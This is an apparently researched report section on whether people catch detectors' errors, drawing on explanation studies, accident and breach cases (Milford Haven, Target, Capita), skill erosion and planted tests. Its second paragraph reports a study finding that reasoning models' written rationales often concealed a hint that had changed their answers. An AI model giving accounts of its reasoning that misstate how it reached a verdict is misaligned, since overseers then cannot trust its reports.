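Rastogi and colleagues' own proposal includes an example with three log entries from one machine: a failed password for "admin", a switch by "admin" to the account with full control, and a connection to an outside address. Their model narrative describes a break-in by repeated password guessing, a takeover of the machine, and possible theft of data. It links the sequence to a catalogued attack technique that uses the Windows command shell. But the log contains only one failed password and no successful login, and its commands come from Unix systems, not Windows. The story could still be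 broadly right. An analyst who can see the log entries can find both errors in a minute, but the narrative alone gives no reason to suspect them.

A tool's written explanation can misdescribe the tool's own reasoning as well as the events. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models test questions that contained a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the rates may have changed, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat a written rationale as a record of how the tool reached its verdict. The claims about the network are the useful part for an analyst, because someone can check them.

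### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, is the only one of these studies that added explanations to a detector in live use. It found that analysts seldom looked at them. The researchers worked with a team of 11 analysts who already used a classifier for malicious files. They added a chart of the ten features that had most influenced each verdict, with red bars for features typical of malware and green bars for those typical of harmless files. They recorded the analysts' clicks for 36 days before adding the chart and 43 days after.

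The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. They opened the older explanation display for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new one for two of the eight promoted afterwards. Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but four openings are too few to support a conclusion either way. They also recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether the analysts were right. Only one of the 11 analysts answered the survey about trust.

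The chart went unused partly because it sat in a folded menu in a different program from the one where analysts recorded their decisions, and because some analysts had missed the training day. The more fundamental reason was that analysts had to examine the file anyway, so working out why one detector among several had flagged it was an extra step. The three people who maintained the classifier were more interested in the chart because their job was to find the classifier's errors and retrain it, and they asked for a confidence figure that the chart lacked. Explanations of why a detector raised an alarm may therefore be most useful to the people who repair the detector, while those who judge its alarms need evidence about the case.

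*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. These included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For some patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's diagnosis. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw the diagnosis alone, and the others also saw an explanation, a version of the X-ray that highlighted the areas that had influenced the model.

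The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One, for instance, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. In these cases the highlighted areas were irrelevant to the disease, which could have revealed the bias.

| AI model's output | Change in diagnostic accuracy without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
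| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The changes are relative to the 73% of diagnoses that clinicians got right without any AI. With the biased model, the explanation raised accuracy by 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the highlighting was useless. But even at the favourable end of that interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without the model's diagnosis. They were also answering an online survey, and might examine a real patient more carefully.

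Highlighting on an X-ray shows where a model found something, but not what it found. A clinician who sees a marked patch of lung can't tell whether the model responded to fluid, a rib or a blur in the image. The biased models' explanations did contain a clue to the bias, but to use it, clinicians had to consider whether the marked area made medical sense.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people stop in this way. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to decide before they saw it, wait for it to appear or click to ask for it, and they were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion and explanation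 straight away.

This experiment gives some support to making people decide first, the order that Strigini and colleagues preferred for mammograms. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a hospital that let its staff vote on the software's design might well choose the version that protects patients least. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants weren't professionals, however, and an endoscopist searching live video can't stop to decide first on every frame.

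### Reasons that can be checked

Practitioners ask for explanations and accept tools that provide them, but explanations gave the clinicians little protection against wrong outputs. These findings are compatible because people can accept more of a detector's outputs without getting better at telling which are right.

In the example of 10,000 cases, the detector raises 45 real alarms and 398 false ones. Suppose an analyst escalates 80% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, or 36 attacks and about 40 harmless events. With a fluent explanation added to each alarm, the analyst escalates 90% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones. The analyst now finds 40 or 41 attacks, which could be presented as a success, but also escalates about 80 harmless events, twice as many as before. The analyst's d′ is 2.1 in both cases, so the explanations have only lowered the threshold for escalating,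 as an instruction to escalate more would have done. If the explanations had carried real information, the analyst could have escalated 90% of the real alarms and still only 10% of the false ones, for a d′ of about 2.6.

An explanation can help people notice a detector's errors when it directs them to evidence that would look different if the detector were wrong, and when checking that evidence is easier than redoing the whole task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was difficult, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong answers. Checking whether a marked path runs into a wall is much easier than solving a hard maze. When the task was easy, the explanation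 gave people little they couldn't quickly find out themselves.

Detectors differ in how closely they resemble the maze. An analyst can check "More than 50 requests in a second" by counting, and "This file contacts a server that criminals are known to use" with one search. A time-to-live of 254 is just as easy to confirm, but confirming it doesn't show that the traffic is hostile. An endoscopist can inspect the tissue inside a box on the screen, so the box is already a checkable reason, and a heat map over the same tissue would add little.

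Checking also depends on what the operator knows. The university's analysts knew the students, so they could reject the companion's suggestion that the students' home-made connections were suspicious. Someone new to the network might have agreed with the same draft. Explanations are therefore a weak substitute for skill, though interviewees tend to recommend them for beginners. One of Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees thought that an alarm with an explanation could be like a colleague talking to a junior analyst. The idea is attractive for training, but junior analysts are also the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

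None of this helps much with misses, because an explanation normally accompanies an alarm, and the detector raised no alarm for the five real cases it missed.

### The case for readable detectors

A readable detector can help people find attacks it would miss before they happen. An analyst who reads a scan rule can see that an attacker sending 40 requests a second will never trigger it, and can then add a rule for slow scans or search for them by hand. SHAP scores for past alarms would not show this gap. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees pointed out a drawback of rules, that attackers can also work them out by sending a lot of traffic and watching what gets blocked.

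Rudin (2019), a computer scientist, made the general case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that any explanation simpler than the model itself must be wrong about the model in some cases, and the user can't tell which, because an explanation that matched the model exactly would be the model. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She reports that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful items, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. In one of her examples, a list of three short rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as a secret commercial formula used in American courts.

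But many detectors don't work with such data. Nobody has written a short list of rules that finds polyps in raw video, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so that a reader can see which examples the network matched to a patch. The reader still has to trust the network's measure of resemblance. In security, too, practitioners told Mink and colleagues that machine learning finds subtle patterns that nobody can write a rule for.

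A readable detector that is somewhat less accurate may still be the better choice, because the number of cases found also depends on the operator's judgment. Suppose the readable detector has a d′ of 2.8 and the other has a d′ of 3.0. At the same false-alarm rate of 4%, the readable detector flags about 43 of the 50 real cases and the other flags about 45. An operator who sees only the alarms and recognises 80% of the real ones will find 34 cases with the readable detector and 36 with the other. If a readable reason raised the operator's share to 90%, the readable detector's total would be 38, two more than the other's.

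If the readable detector's owner lowers its threshold to get back to 45 hits, it raises about 640 false alarms instead of 398. Eriksson and Grov argue that a security team could prefer a tool with more false alarms if each alarm were easier to analyse. Here, the time spent on each alarm would have to fall by more than a third to keep the workload the same. Their interviewees didn't expect readable alarms to save any time, and the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study would probably have got rid of the tool before it could.

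It is also uncertain whether people correct a model better when they can read it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who saw the model's few inputs and their weights were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants weren't estate agents and had no reason to study the model for long. A security analyst who works with the same rules every week may do better, but no experiment covered here has tested that.

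An organisation can often use both rules and machine learning to monitor its network. Ten of Mink and colleagues' 18 interviewees combined the two, and one estimated that rules could handle more than 90% of detection, leaving the rest to models. The manager whose staff went looking for rule authors said that even his best people's rules lasted only 30 to 90 days, and that keeping them current took a large number of analysts. If those analysts leave, their successors may find the rules almost as hard to interpret as a neural network.

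## Accident reports and case studies of failed oversight

Experimenters can control a detector's errors, but they can't stage a refinery fire or have people use the same tool for seven years. Investigators of real failures start with the damage and use alarm logs, interviews and company files to reconstruct what led to it. Sometimes they find enough to tell whether the operators trusted a detector that was wrong, never examined the evidence, or examined it and misjudged it.

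### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. One of them broke heavy oil into lighter products, and operators tried to keep it running. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an investigation report by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. The liquid overflowed through the pressure relief system into the pipework leading to the flare, where a refinery burns off waste gas, and one of those pipes broke.

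As well as the false valve reading, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to HSE's full investigation report of 1997. That is an average of one alarm every 2.4 seconds, which would give each operator 4.8 seconds per alarm if they divided the work perfectly. If reading an alarm, finding its cause and responding took only 30 seconds, they could have handled 44 alarms and would have left 231 unanswered.

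Accurate detectors can produce a flood of alarms like this, because one blocked outlet can push a dozen levels, pressures and flows past their limits, and each sets off its own alarm. The laboratory experiments on false alarms therefore explain little about Milford Haven, where operators would have run out of time even if they had believed every alarm.

Automation bias may explain why the operators accepted the false reading that the valve was open, since the plant was not behaving as it should have with the valve open. But the evidence against the reading was hard to see. HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. A display comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have exposed the false reading. Without one, the operators had to piece together the evidence from separate screens while alarms kept arriving.

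The better-supported explanation is that the operators never examined the decisive evidence because they had too little time. Nothing suggests that they were complacent. Skill may have mattered too, since HSE recommended preparing and assessing staff for high-stress conditions and giving them clear guidance on when to shut a plant down. But the operators may never have had that skill, so the recommendation isn't evidence that automation had eroded it.

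### Limits on alarm rates

Process industries responded by treating the operator's time as a limited resource when designing alarm systems. A summary of the accident by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends documenting the response each alarm requires and limiting the number of alarms to what a control board operator can effectively monitor. By this standard, an alarm that requires no response is unnecessary.

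In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems. Its recommended limits for each operator were about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running and ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at a rate of 250 every ten minutes, 25 times the limit for an upset. The International Society of Automation later adopted similar figures in a standard, which gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood.

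Engineers can reduce the number of alarms without losing information by grouping those that follow from a single fault, silencing those from equipment that is switched off on purpose, and ranking the rest by urgency. Raising the thresholds is quicker, but the system then detects fewer real faults. A plant that reports only its alarm rate could meet the limit with either approach.

The limits also suit plants better than SOCs. An operator can often respond to a high tank level in a minute or two, but the student analysts at the American university typically took between 8 and 20 minutes per ticket, even with an AI companion. At that pace, one alarm every ten minutes could keep an analyst busy all day.

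### A correct alarm at Target

In late 2013, criminals infected the US retailer Target's computers with software that stole customers' card details. A tool made by the company FireEye detected it. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes a press account of alerts on 30 November and again on 2 December, when the attackers installed a new version. They had not yet begun sending the stolen data out of Target's network.

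*Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that a monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The Daily Dot, summarising the story, blamed employees who ignored the warnings. But Target told Reuters that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

If Target's version is right, the analysts looked at the evidence and wrongly dismissed a correct alert, which is the opposite of automation bias. They may have lacked skill, or they may have come to demand more evidence before acting because they had rightly dismissed many similar alerts. None of these accounts includes the figures needed to tell which, such as how many alerts the team judged in those weeks and how many were real.

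The tool could also have deleted the malicious software by itself. Target's security team had switched that function off before the attack, according to the *Bloomberg* report relayed in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014). Two security specialists told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched it off, because the tool was known for wrongly flagging harmless data, and a wrong deletion could halt a company's email and web traffic. The detector from the 10,000-case example, for example, would delete 398 harmless items along with 45 hostile ones. Switching deletion off was defensible, but it meant only a prompt human decision could stop the theft.

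These accounts are closer to one source than to several. Reuters journalist Chiacu reported that US Senate staff found no indication that Target had responded to the malware warnings, and that they concluded other automated warnings had revealed how the attackers would carry the data out. Yet Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014) points out that the staff analysed information that had already been reported, so their agreement with the press adds little confirmation. *Rockefeller*, the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the staff report, is more careful, saying that Target "possibly failed" to take several opportunities to prevent a theft affecting as many as 110 million people.

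### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

In a better-documented case of the same kind, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) draws on an investigation by Microsoft, Capita's incident report and the company's answers to formal questions. An employee's computer downloaded a malicious file at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, and the detector raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later.

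| Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| About 50 minutes | A second alert tells the SOC that it is missing its response target |
| 4 hours 21 minutes | The attacker logs in with an administrator's account |
| 29 hours | The security software detects the theft of passwords on the computer |
| 58 hours | The SOC isolates the computer |
| 7 days 9 hours | The attacker begins copying data out of the network |
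| 8 days 16 hours | The attacker begins deploying ransomware, which locks up the company's systems |

By the time the SOC isolated the first computer, the attacker no longer needed it. The theft eventually covered the records of 6,656,037 people.

Capita's target was to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, it managed between 19% and 29%. Capita said its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. High-priority alerts did double in March, but the SOC had done worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. Often only one analyst was on shift, although the ICO considers three typical for a company of that size.

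The regulator cites studies suggesting that 200 alerts a day require three to five analysts per shift. Arithmetic gives a similar answer. At 15 minutes each, 200 alerts take 50 hours of work a day. One analyst on every shift, working without breaks, provides 24 hours, enough for 96 alerts. The other 104 would add to the backlog every day, however skilled or attentive the analyst is.

The evidence suggests that nobody examined the alarms in time, mainly because of staffing. It would be unfair to call this complacency. Lack of skill may have contributed, because Capita said it did not recognise at the time that the file was a downloader for QakBot, a program criminals use to prepare ransomware attacks. The ICO lists inadequate staffing, insufficient training and inefficient processes as possible causes without choosing between them.

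Capita disputed that nothing had happened for 58 hours. It said its software had stopped the malicious process at once, and that the SOC had asked for the laptop to be taken off the network because it could not immediately do this itself. The regulator replied that Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers, and that the process had still run long enough to install the attacker's tools.

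As at Target, no automatic response contained the attack. Capita's SOC had no means of isolating a computer automatically, although the maker of its detection software advertised isolation with a single click. The trade-off was different from Target's, though, because isolating one laptop by mistake inconveniences one employee until somebody checks it, whereas deleting a harmless file might stop a whole company's email. Even with nine false alarms for every real one, a company might accept nine such interruptions to contain one attacker within minutes.

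The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the attack. The four-hour figure depends on this attacker's pace. The ICO's notice also quotes an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers take just under two hours on average to move from the first computer they compromise to another, so a four-hour response would often be too late.

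### Seven years without checking

None of these failures shows a skill fading over years. The most detailed case of that comes from accounting. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm in Northern Europe that had used one program for seven years to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. (This appears to be the case Lenharo's article described, with a longer period of use.) The program, which was not a detector, calculated how much value each asset lost every year, tracked the differences between the accounting and tax rules, and filled in the tax forms.

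The program made almost no errors, so the accountants' loss of skill had no visible effect. The tax office had routinely asked questions about the reports, but these nearly stopped. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but began submitting them unchecked. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer into the reply. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked at the explanations, just as the security analysts left their explanation charts unopened.

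As a precaution, managers had appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others. The firm did not test the others' knowledge or require them to attend outside courses, and one recalled often not paying attention in the internal sessions because the software had already worked everything out. Because results were good, nobody saw a reason to be stricter. In Gan and Gan's model, managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, whereas these managers did not foresee it.

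In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, and the accountant with the special training soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences between accounting and tax values, because the old program had always done it and the accountants had not known the step existed. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's maker to find the error and correct the reports. When a director asked one accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

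Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a circle. People relied on the program because it saved work, and they stopped checking because it was reliable. Without checking, they lost the understanding they would have needed to do the work themselves, which made them more dependent on the program. On this account, complacency caused the loss of skill, so the two are not rival explanations.

This case gives more direct evidence of skill loss than the others, but it involves several kinds of loss. One accountant had 15 years at the firm and felt unsure how to do a task she had once known. Two others had joined the department at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the difficult parts. The firm also lost some knowledge when one employee left. All of this made the firm less able to do the work, but only the first accountant's loss of skill is deskilling.

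The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, beginning in November 2016, after the change of system. They did not test anyone's skill, and people looking back may misjudge what they used to know. The accounting errors are stronger evidence, because the firm made them and outsiders noticed them.

The most useful lesson for detection is that the accountants forgot to do a step at all, rather than just becoming slow or inaccurate at it. A security analyst whose tool has always combined two sets of logs might likewise never think of comparing them by hand. Tax officials noticed the accountants' mismatch, but there is usually no such check when an endoscopist misses a polyp. However, endoscopists using detection software still examine the bowel themselves, so they hand over less of the task than the accountants did.

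The firm did recover. Accountants worked out the program's logic from its old spreadsheets, studied the tax rules, wrote manuals and attended newly compulsory training. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm chose the new system, but a hospital or a SOC could rarely wait that long.

### Why the right alarm looks obvious afterwards

People who write about accidents already know which alarm mattered. The article that Schneier quotes calls Target's alerts "impossible to miss". *Target ignored its own warning system* reports that staff at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, ignored almost 60,000 alarms set off by intruders because they took them for false positives. The staff saw these alarms one at a time, among all the others, and had no list showing which belonged to an attack, so counting them together afterwards makes the warning look clearer than it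 was at the time.

The Capita notice shows the same difficulty. The ICO says the first alert was written in plain English, with clear and obvious phrases such as "Privilege Escalation". It also argues that the software should have raised the alert to the highest priority after identifying the attacker's tools. Both criticisms may be fair, but the second weakens the first as a criticism of the analyst on duty. An analyst with a long queue of high-priority alerts had less reason to start with this one if the software had ranked it too low. Investigators could test how obvious the alert was by giving that morning's whole queue to analysts who did not know the outcome.

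Hindsight affects the choice of cause as well. A regulator has to decide whether a company broke the law, so it looks for things the company should have done. ICO's *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) also reports that people had flagged weaknesses in Capita's administrator accounts at least three times and the company had not fixed them. A quick response might have stopped this attacker but left those weaknesses in place for others. Capita admitted the regulator's findings in a settlement that reduced the fine from a proposed £45 million, so no court tested the competing explanations.

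Accident reports and case studies rarely record successful interventions. Suppose detectors fail 1,000 times across an industry and operators correct 950 of the failures. The other 50 lead to accidents, and each report describes an operator who did not catch the error. If operators had corrected only 500, there would be ten times as many reports, but each would still describe an operator who did not catch the error. Capita's staff successfully intervened on 28 March, the day before the theft of data began, by taking three suspicious devices offline, but the public knows about this only because the attacker got through elsewhere.

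One accident also can't show how dangerous a practice is, because the same practice may have done no harm on hundreds of other days. Capita's monthly figures are unusual because they cover those other days too. Month after month, roughly three in four high-priority alerts waited more than an hour for a response, so the delay in March was normal for that SOC, though its consequences were exceptional. However, the regulator removed the numbers of alerts from the published notice, so outsiders can't calculate how often a late response led to a theft.

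## Rules, audits and planted tests of operators' skill

Outsiders learned how slowly Capita's SOC answered its alerts only because a theft led to an investigation. An organisation can try to find out sooner whether its operators would still catch a detector's errors. It can require a minimum amount of practice, have auditors examine its arrangements, plant test cases in operators' ordinary work, or have people review a sample of cases the detector dismissed.

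### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear power has detailed rules on practice. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Someone who falls short must do the job for 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning. Operators who work shifts anyway need no extra hours to meet the quarterly minimum. One who has moved to an office job and wants to stay active must spend about one working hour in nine on shift.

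The shift count measures presence. An operator could spend all 56 hours watching a plant that runs smoothly, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about. The count also allows long gaps. Someone who works seven shifts at the start of January and seven at the end of June meets the minimum for both quarters, with more than five months in between.

Operators practise and take tests under a separate requalification programme. It covers 27 operations and failures, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators go through 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years. They use a simulator where necessary. They also take a written examination and an annual operating test, in which they must show they can carry out a sample of the actions their job requires.

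The operating test measures performance, so it is much better evidence of skill than the shift count. But operators know they are being tested, and the list of failures is public. The studies of fault-finding suggest that drills on known faults do little to prepare operators for new ones. Two of the listed failures that most resemble a faulty detector, a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunctioning automatic control system, are on the two-year cycle. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors aim to observe control room work and requalification training every quarter, but may put this off when little of importance is happening in the control room. They may therefore spend less time observing quiet monitoring, when attention is most likely to fade.

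A separate set of US reactor rules leaves more to the company running the plant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, the company designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, and the Commission approves it. The section sets no minimum number of shifts and allows up to 24 months between requalification examinations. Operators who fail one must stop work until they have retrained and passed. This flexibility may suit plants that need little human control, but makes it harder to compare how much practice operators get at different plants.

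Airline pilots have a simpler minimum. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who misses this minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The text does not require pilots to fly any of these by hand. A pilot could meet the minimum and still never practise with all the automation off, like most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study.

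A hospital could copy these rules by requiring a certain number of unaided cases per quarter, but how useful that would be depends on the base rate. At the 0.5% base rate of the 10,000-case example, a reader who examines 200 images unaided will see one real case on average, and more than a third of the time will see none. By contrast, at the Polish centres' earlier detection rate, an endoscopist would find adenomas in five or six of 20 unaided colonoscopies. For rare targets, simulating the event, as the nuclear industry does, makes more sense than counting hours.

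Readers also miss more real cases when they practise unaided. If the reader alone recognises 80% of real cases and the reader and detector together find 98%, each reader would miss about one additional case every five or six quarters. The hospital can avoid most of these misses by running the detector after the reader has recorded an answer, which also gives the reader immediate feedback. That works for X-rays, but an endoscopist who has already withdrawn the endoscope would have to repeat the examination.

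### An audit of who was counting

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, could not tell auditors how often US airline pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis existed to check this. In 2013 the FAA had encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually, but it had not found out whether they did.

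The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand.

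With only nine airlines in the sample, two out of nine is compatible with a true share from about 3% to 60%. The finding about the FAA does not depend on the sample, because FAA officials said they had no analysis.

Formal tests of pilots also had a weakness, because pilots could use the autopilot during them. An examiner who evaluated pilots on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making errors. A hospital that let radiologists use detection software during their annual assessment would have the same problem, since a good score could be due largely to the software.

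Asking pilots about their practice would not have filled the gap. The auditors cite a 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation in which 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores for manoeuvres on basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the score of 4 that met the FAA's standard.

The auditors recommended metrics that airlines could use to evaluate how well pilots monitor the aircraft, and standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual flying. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. On manual flying, it cited a 2013 rule that added manually flown arrivals and departures to pilots' training. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew this would be enough, and left both recommendations open. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022),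 a nonbinding circular, advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights.

The auditors took about 20 months and did not test any pilots. They found that hardly anyone was measuring practice, a finding one step further removed from detection than practice itself. An audit of this kind is still worth having because encouraging practice can look like a safeguard for years if nobody counts how much practice follows. Detection software could do this counting with little extra work by recording, for each case, whether it was switched on and whether the operator gave an answer before seeing its marks.

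### Fictional guns in real luggage

Airports test screeners' detection directly through threat image projection, in which a computer inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The computer has to show soon afterwards that the threat was fictional, or staff would search the bag for a weapon that isn't there. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), FAA officials introduced the system to make screeners more diligent and better at detecting threats, and to record their responses. The idea is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964.

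Planted images raise the base rate that screeners experience. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a real weapon and the computer adds a fictional one to every fiftieth bag. Screeners then meet about 201 weapons in 10,000 bags instead of one. Judging by the experiments on rare targets, they should search longer and report more objects, including more harmless ones. If they can't tell fictional weapons from real ones, this should also help them find the real ones. It would help less with a kind of weapon missing from the image library, because that kind stays as rare as before.

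The score therefore applies only while the airport is planting images. If an airport planted images for a month to measure performance and then stopped, the hit rate could fall again because screeners would rarely see a weapon.

The score also needs many images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over time and using a large, representative library that takes account of each image's difficulty. Researchers later analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, or roughly 400 per screener per year. As long as the images were not too easy, about 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners.

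Tracking one person's decline takes more data than ranking colleagues. If a screener's hit rate is 80%, a score based on 100 images has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the airport would need about 290 images from before the fall and 290 from after it. At 400 images a year, collecting each set would take more than eight months, which is fast enough to catch a slow loss of skill but not a sudden one.

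The same researchers compared screeners' planted-image scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images also tended to do better in the covert tests. The airport had run 1,184 covert tests on 474 screeners, an average of 2.5 each. That was too few to assess individuals, but the results could still support planted images as a measure.

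Screeners who rated a sample of planted images judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without being good at finding weapons. In an experiment with 12 screeners, they found a larger share of the planted threats than of threats that a training program had merged into bags by a different method. But in another study, only one image in six had flaws, and the flaws had little effect on detection.

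Planted images can also show when performance drops during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre's newsletter, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session.

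To test whether operators would catch a detector's misses, an organisation has to plant cases that the detector doesn't flag, or hide the flag. Otherwise it tests only how well they judge alarms. Suppose a hospital adds 100 unflagged cancers to the 9,557 unflagged cases in the example. One in 92 unflagged cases would then be a cancer, instead of about one in 1,900. Reading the added cases at two minutes each would take a little over three hours. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did something similar with mammogram readers, and *SAIBERSOC* offers a way to run such tests in a SOC. Inserting a fictional polyp into live colonoscopy video would be unsafe, because the endoscopist might try to remove it.

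A hit rate on planted cases measures actual detection, but an operator who becomes suspicious of everything will score well, so the organisation also has to count false alarms. Putting together a set of planted cases is a larger problem. They should resemble the cases the detector misses, and the organisation can't know what those look like until somebody has found some.

### Reviewing what the detector dismissed

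One way to find cases the detector missed is to review those it did not flag. In the 10,000-case example, it missed five, or about one in every 1,900 unflagged cases, so a reviewer who recognises 80% of real cases would have to look at about 2,400 on average to find one. At two minutes each, that would take 80 hours, or two working weeks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the same reviewer would need to look at about 7,200 cases, which would take six weeks.

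Finding no misses in a smaller sample is weak evidence that the detector works well. If a perfect reviewer examines 1,000 random unflagged cases and finds no misses, the detector's hit rate could still be as low as about 61%. Sampling is better at revealing a large drop in the hit rate. A random sample of 2,000 cases would contain about one miss if the detector were working normally, but about five if it caught only half of the real cases.

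Most detectors give each case a score, which can shorten the search. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, three of the five misses are among the 600 cases just below the threshold.

| Unflagged cases | Number | Misses among them | Cases reviewed per miss | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the threshold | 600 | 3 | 200 | 20 |
| All others | 8,957 | 2 | About 4,480 | 299 |

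Reviewing the 600 is an efficient way to find misses for a test library, but the organisation learns little from it about cases that the detector confidently rated harmless, such as polyps of a type missing from its training images. The review therefore also needs to include some randomly chosen cases.

Targets are as rare for reviewers as for anyone else who searches unflagged cases, so reviewers will miss some. Mixing in known cases would keep them more alert and show how much they miss. If they recognised 80% of the known cases and found four new ones, the sample probably contained about five new ones in total.

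Sampling measures actual detection, mainly by the detector. It also measures detection by the operator when the operator has already searched the same cases and also found nothing. A separate reviewer must then check those cases, because someone who reviews their own past decisions may repeat them.

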